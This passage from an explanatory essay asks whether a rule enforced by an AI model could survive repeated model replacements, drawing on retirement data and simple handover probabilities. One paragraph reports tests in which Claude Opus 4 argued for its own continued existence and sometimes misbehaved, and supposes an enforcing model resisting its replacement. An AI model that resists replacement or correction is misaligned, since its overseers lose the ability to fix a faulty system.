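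Both sources concern how well training carries over to new situations within a single model, not whether a rule lasts through a series of models with different training and abilities. They are still relevant, because each successor will encounter situations that its training didn't cover, and any weakness in the training method could cause new problems each time a model is replaced.

A model might also oppose its replacement. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially when its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no other option. Anthropic retired Opus 4 on schedule in June 2026. An enforcing model with real authority over police or soldiers would have far more means to resist. Its resistance could protect a rule from a careless successor, but it could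 equally stop people from correcting a faulty model.

### Would the turnover slow down?

Today's short service lives probably result largely from rapid progress and competition. By endoflife.date's count, Anthropic released six versions of Claude in 2024, seven in 2025 and 15 in 2026 up to late November. Models were retired sooner as releases sped up. An actor with no rivals would face less pressure to replace a working model. Replacement would also be less attractive if the technology matured, because new models would offer smaller gains.

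Some kinds of model, such as embedding models, already last longer. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings. Lists from different models aren't comparable, so a customer who changes models has to process the whole archive again. OpenAI still offers an embedding model from 2022 and has announced no end date for it, according to endoflife.date. Google plans to keep an embedding model released in May 2024 until April 2027, nearly three times as long as it kept the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in the same month. The difficulty of switching probably explains part of this, though embedding models are also cheaper to run.

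OpenAI's moderation models, which check text for harmful content, are the closest on these lists to a system that enforces rules. The first family ran from August 2022 to October 2025, a little over three years. Its successor has run since September 2024 and has no retirement date. A model that applies a fixed set of rules may not need to match the latest chatbot, so its owner has less reason to replace it.

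Some pressure to replace models would remain even without competition. If a model stayed in place for decades, people who dislike its rule would have decades to search for inputs that fool it. New filters can block some of these inputs, as they did for Fable 5, but each filter also changes what the system does. The model's knowledge would also go out of date.

Even at a slower pace of one replacement every 16 months, an arrangement would need 750 handovers in 1,000 years. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the rule, and nobody could correct a mistake later, the rule would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving them all. In the earlier example of software rewritten every 30 years, the chance was 72%.
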